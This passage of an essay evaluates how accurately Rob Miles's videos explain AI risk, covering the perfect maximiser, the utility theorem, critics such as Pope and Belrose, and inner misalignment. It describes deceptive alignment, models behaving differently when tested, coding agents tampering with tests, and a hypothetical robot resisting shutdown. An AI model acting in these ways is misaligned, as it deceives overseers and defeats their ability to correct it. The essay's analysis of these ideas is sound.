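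A survey of this kind would also need to test understanding, because a misleading video can change minds too. Martin Percy, who makes interactive training videos, pointed out that YouTube doesn't show creators what viewers have learned. He cited research on his own CPR course that retested learners six months after the training. Researchers could test Miles's viewers in a similar way, by asking them why the tea robot resists being switched off and then having them predict what a different machine would do.

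## Do the simplified explanations misrepresent the technical work?

In 2025 Miles told Shapira that simplifying never has to involve a false sentence, and that he couldn't bring himself to say one in a video. But a video can follow that rule and still leave viewers with the wrong picture. For example, a perfect tea-maximiser would resist anyone who tried to switch it off, but a viewer who hears only that may conclude that today's AI models are perfect maximisers, which they aren't.

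The individual statements in Miles's tea robot and stamp collector examples are largely accurate. He is less precise in interviews, where he has no script. He told Clearer Thinking that humanity would either achieve everything it hopes for or destroy itself "completely or worse", but a few minutes later he allowed for an outcome that is only slightly positive. He also told Shapira he was fairly confident that we'll be fine if humanity makes all the right choices, which is close to true by definition. These remarks wouldn't teach anyone bad computer science. It is harder to say what viewers come to believe about real AI systems, and that depends mostly on two ideas, the perfect maximiser and inner misalignment.

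### The perfect maximiser

Miles admits that no real system is an expected utility maximiser, but expects the problems in his stories to grow as systems get closer to being one. The usual reason for thinking they will get closer is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. Tim Scarfe and Keith Duggar discussed it with Miles in their 2023 MLST episode.

The theorem is about choices between gambles. Suppose an agent can compare any two gambles and its preferences never go round in a circle. Suppose also that if it ranks A above B and B above C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to it as B. Finally, mixing the same third option into two gambles never changes which of them it prefers. Then you can give every outcome x a number u(x) so that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher value of

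p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

where each p is the probability of that outcome. In other words, the agent chooses as if it were maximising expected utility.

An agent that breaks these conditions can end up worse off. For example, a robot might prefer tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea, and be willing to pay a penny for each improvement. If it starts with water, it pays to swap it for coffee, then for tea, then for water again, and ends up where it started but three pence poorer. Developers want competent systems, so they have a reason to remove such behaviour, which makes Miles's idealisation worth studying.

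But the theorem doesn't imply that an agent will behave like the tea robot. It shows that you can describe the agent's choices with a utility function, but not whether the agent has anything like one inside it. It also doesn't specify what the function rewards. A robot that twitches in a corner forever is maximising a utility function that gives 1 to twitching forever and 0 to everything else. Another function could give high numbers to stopping when asked and leaving vases alone. To get the tea robot, you need two more assumptions, which Miles makes in his stories without arguing for them: that the system cares more about how the world ends up than about its own behaviour, and that its idea of a good result leaves out much of what people value.

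The MLST hosts had little time to press him on this. According to their timestamps, the two-hour episode spent a little over three minutes on utility functions, a little over two on the orthogonality thesis and goal preservation, about three on criticism of the communities that worry about existential risk, and less than one on the use of human-like language for machines. The hosts did raise Miles's own videos with him, which most critics of the maximiser argument never do, but the part on what he had changed his mind about and learned from several years of making them lasted only 24 seconds.

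Quintin Pope, a machine learning researcher, disputes the added assumptions in his 2023 essay *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*. Pope was responding to Yudkowsky, not Miles, but the two men's arguments overlap a lot. One of Yudkowsky's examples is an AI that has to duplicate a strawberry and do nothing else. According to a reader's summary on the essay's page, Pope thinks this isn't very hard in principle, but you would start with an AI that has broader goals and then direct it towards strawberries. People develop many general goals, and AI training data contains far more examples of people pursuing complex goals than of people obsessed with one thing.

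If Pope is right, the tea robot is an odd starting point, because a system that learned about tea from people would probably also have learned their reluctance to break vases. This is a good objection to treating the robot as a forecast, which Miles says he doesn't do. It is less reassuring about systems that developers later train by trial and error, scoring only whether they complete the task. Coding agents sometimes pass a test by tampering with it instead of fixing the program. This supports Miles's claim that goals are hard to specify, because the developers scored something other than what they wanted. It doesn't show that the agent has a single goal or would sacrifice everything else to pass the test.

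Pope and Yudkowsky also disagree about evolution. Yudkowsky argues that you can't rely on gradient descent, the procedure that repeatedly adjusts a neural network to reduce its errors, to give an AI the goal you want. His example is that evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet people invented contraception. Pope considers this a poor comparison because evolution shaped how brains learn, while gradient descent works directly on what the network has learned. Miles has discussed in a podcast interview why gradient descent may not be much like evolution, and why that doesn't mean we're safe. His position is reasonable, because rejecting one argument for danger doesn't show that AI is safe.

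Pope and another researcher, Nora Belrose, have criticised a kind of reasoning that Miles's stories encourage. Miles says there are many ways to score well that a designer wouldn't want. Belrose and Pope reply that there are far more networks that memorise their training examples and fail on everything else than networks that generalise, yet training usually finds ones that generalise. The number of bad possibilities is therefore weak evidence of how often training produces one, so even if the orthogonality thesis is true, the number of possible stamp collectors doesn't make one likely.

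One reply in Miles's defence draws on a criticism of shard theory, which Pope helped develop. The theory treats a mind's values as a collection of smaller drives, or shards, that different situations bring out. The forum writer ricraz complains in *ricraz's Shortform* that its supporters are so determined to rebut the maximiser that they ignore how rational agents emerge from collections of shards. In people, ordinary concern for others can grow into a strict utilitarianism that overrides other concerns. If the drives of AI systems merge in a similar way, a system that starts as a jumble of drives may still end up as a maximiser. Miles's explanation depends on something like this being true, and the comparison with people is only modest evidence for it.

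Some people who share Miles's worry would rather drop the maximiser. Leventov, in *Roman Leventov's Shortform*, criticised an MLST host and a guest other than Miles for reducing the problem to "dated ideas of utility maximisation". He argued that instrumental convergence doesn't depend on utility maximisation and would appear in any reasonable agent design. He also said that the forum LessWrong considers the idea refuted, but his evidence was one highly upvoted post, which shows only that many readers liked it. His main point is still sound, because an agent with a dozen goals that it weighs badly has some reason to stay switched on. How strong that reason is depends on its other goals, and if one of them is to do as it's told, it may let you switch it off.

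Miles also has an argument that doesn't depend on the maximiser. He told Clearer Thinking that even without the arguments that disaster is the default, AI will have a very large impact and nobody has a good argument that the default is a good outcome. He put this to Shapira in engineering terms, saying that people who build something that could kill large numbers of people should have a technical case that it won't fail if their assumptions are correct, so that the only remaining risk is that they have made a mistake. Even if Pope and Belrose are right about everything above, developers would still need to make that case. This argument is much less memorable than the example of a robot that fights to keep you from pressing its stop button, and it supports a weaker conclusion, that nobody has shown AI to be safe rather than that it will go wrong.

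### Inner misalignment

Miles's 2021 video *The OTHER AI Alignment Problem: Mesa-Optimizers and Inner Alignment* explains a paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). Training is a search in which gradient descent looks for a network with a low loss, which measures how badly the network performs. The network it finds may also search, by considering possible plans and choosing between them according to its own objective. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimiser and its objective the mesa-objective.

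This gives designers two problems, which Hubinger described on the podcast AXRP (2021). Outer alignment means getting the loss function to match what people want. Inner alignment means getting the model's own objective to match the loss function. The tea robot is a failure of outer alignment, because its designer left the vase out of the loss function. It would be a failure of inner alignment if the loss function had been perfect and training had still produced a robot with a different objective.

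The most worrying version is deceptive alignment. Suppose a model has the wrong objective but can identify the one its designers are training it on. It can work out that if it scores badly, training will change it and its own objective won't be met. So it does what the designers want for as long as that serves its own objective. During training, its behaviour would look the same as that of a model that shared their goal.

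The video's title keeps the paper's main distinction but sounds a little more certain than the paper. Hubinger and colleagues ask under what circumstances trained models will be optimisers, and warn that such a model "might not be optimizing for the right objective". "The other alignment problem" sounds like something researchers have already found. The difference is small, and a problem can deserve attention before anyone has run into it, but viewers may not notice that Hubinger and colleagues are partly asking whether this will happen at all.

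Viewers' later writing gives some idea of what they understood. *Mesa-Optimization*, an explainer written as if for a ten-year-old, borrows an image from the video and describes the inner and outer problems correctly. But it says that simple AI systems may not count as mesa-optimisers because their behaviour isn't complex enough, whereas Hubinger's test is whether the system searches for ways to achieve an objective. For example, a huge table of memorised answers could behave in very complicated ways without searching for anything.

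That mistake may be the explainer's own, but Miles's broad use of "agent" makes it easy to make. He once said that a thermostat just about qualifies, because it acts to further a goal. A thermostat follows a fixed rule and doesn't search through plans, so it isn't an optimiser in the sense that matters here. Someone who learns the broad meaning first could easily count too many systems as mesa-optimisers.

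Another viewer said the video had helped them understand the paper, but their summary presents deception as the main reason alignment is hard. The paper treats deceptive alignment as one form of a wider problem, in which a model can have the wrong objective without hiding anything. Both writers were interested enough to publish something, so they probably understood more than most of the audience.

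Researchers disagree about how likely mesa-optimisers are. *Institutional AI* (2026) calls them likely in capable systems, partly because training favours compact solutions, and a short search procedure can produce very complex behaviour. But *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* says that we have "little to no idea" when they can arise. It also rejects the comforting argument that a mesa-optimiser must be more complex than a network that merely predicts, on the grounds that nobody knows how to prove it. Rohin Shah, who founded the Alignment Newsletter that Miles turned into a podcast, at one point thought it very unlikely that most powerful AI systems would be optimisers in the paper's sense, though he still expected them to pursue the wrong goals in new situations. So a technical paper, like a video, can state the idea more firmly than the evidence allows.

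The best-known experiment supports Shah's version better than the stronger one. Koch, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but ignored the coin and ran to the right end.

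The agent was correctly rewarded for reaching the coin, but during training "get the coin" and "go right" led to the same behaviour, and the agent learned the simpler one. This is inner misalignment in the ordinary sense that a trained system pursues a different goal from the one it was trained on. It doesn't show that the agent was deceptive or was searching through plans. A habit of moving right would be enough to explain what it did. Koch and colleagues describe their games as toy environments and hope that others will study the failure in more realistic ones. The website *Goal Misgeneralization* says its videos of the agent are cherry-picked, so they can't be used to judge how often the failure happens, although they do show what it looks like.

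An unsigned note with the same title as Miles's video, *The OTHER AI Alignment Problem*, adds that the inner goal has no explicit representation in current systems. If so, researchers can't read a model's goal directly from its internals and have to infer it from behaviour. The same behaviour often fits several goals, as it did in CoinRun until researchers moved the coin.

In a later Computerphile video, Miles revisits hypothetical concepts from 2017, before today's language models, and introduces his word "Volkswagening" for AI systems that deliberately alter their behaviour, according to an automatic summary by Summify. The name presumably refers to the Volkswagen cars that ran cleaner during emissions tests. A model that behaves well only when it thinks it is being tested would be much closer to deceptive alignment than the CoinRun agent is. To establish deceptive alignment, researchers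 would still have to show that the model was protecting a lasting goal of its own and hadn't just learned that tests call for different behaviour.

### The sceptics he answers

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and a prominent sceptic about AI takeover, argues that intelligence doesn't make a system want to dominate anyone. Miles could accept that, because according to the orthogonality thesis, a system's goals don't follow from its intelligence. They disagree about instrumental convergence, which LeCun thinks designers can prevent by building in objectives and limits. Leventov claims that instrumental convergence would appear even in the design LeCun has proposed for autonomous AI.

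The notes to one of Miles's podcast interviews list LeCun being "super confused and confusing" as a topic, but don't explain the reasoning. In the Shapira interview, Shapira, not Miles, said he would never put LeCun on a list of good arguers. LeCun objects to the general case for AI takeover, and his objections would apply to Miles's videos only where the videos rely on the same claims.

Miles dismissed most of the opposing case as "cope", but he also conceded that the arguments on his own side contradict each other in the details. He said the world is full of disputes in which everyone says their opponents have no arguments, and that his own dismissal "sounds exactly like that". He then asked Shapira who on the other side had taught him something new. Shapira suggested the economist Robin Hanson, and then Pope and Belrose, the sceptics Miles admitted he should probably engage with more.

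He blamed part of the problem on the quality of the debate, which he compared to a market for lemons. Buyers who can't tell a good used car from a bad one won't pay much for either, so people with good cars stop selling them. Similarly, people who could argue well about AI expect a poor argument in return and don't bother. This may explain why such exchanges are rare, but Miles is better placed than most to fix the problem, since he has a large audience and a reputation for fairness.

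Pope's objection also matters more now than it did when Miles first described the stamp collector, because the leading AI systems learn from enormous amounts of human writing. Miles told Shapira that he didn't feel he had learned much about AI since 2022, as the models had mostly got bigger in the way he expected. His description of how the models improved is fair, but it doesn't settle whether learning from people gives them more human goals. *10 Reasons to Ignore AI Safety* shows viewers what is wrong with some bad arguments, but unless Miles gives Pope and Belrose the same attention, many of those viewers will assume there are no better arguments.
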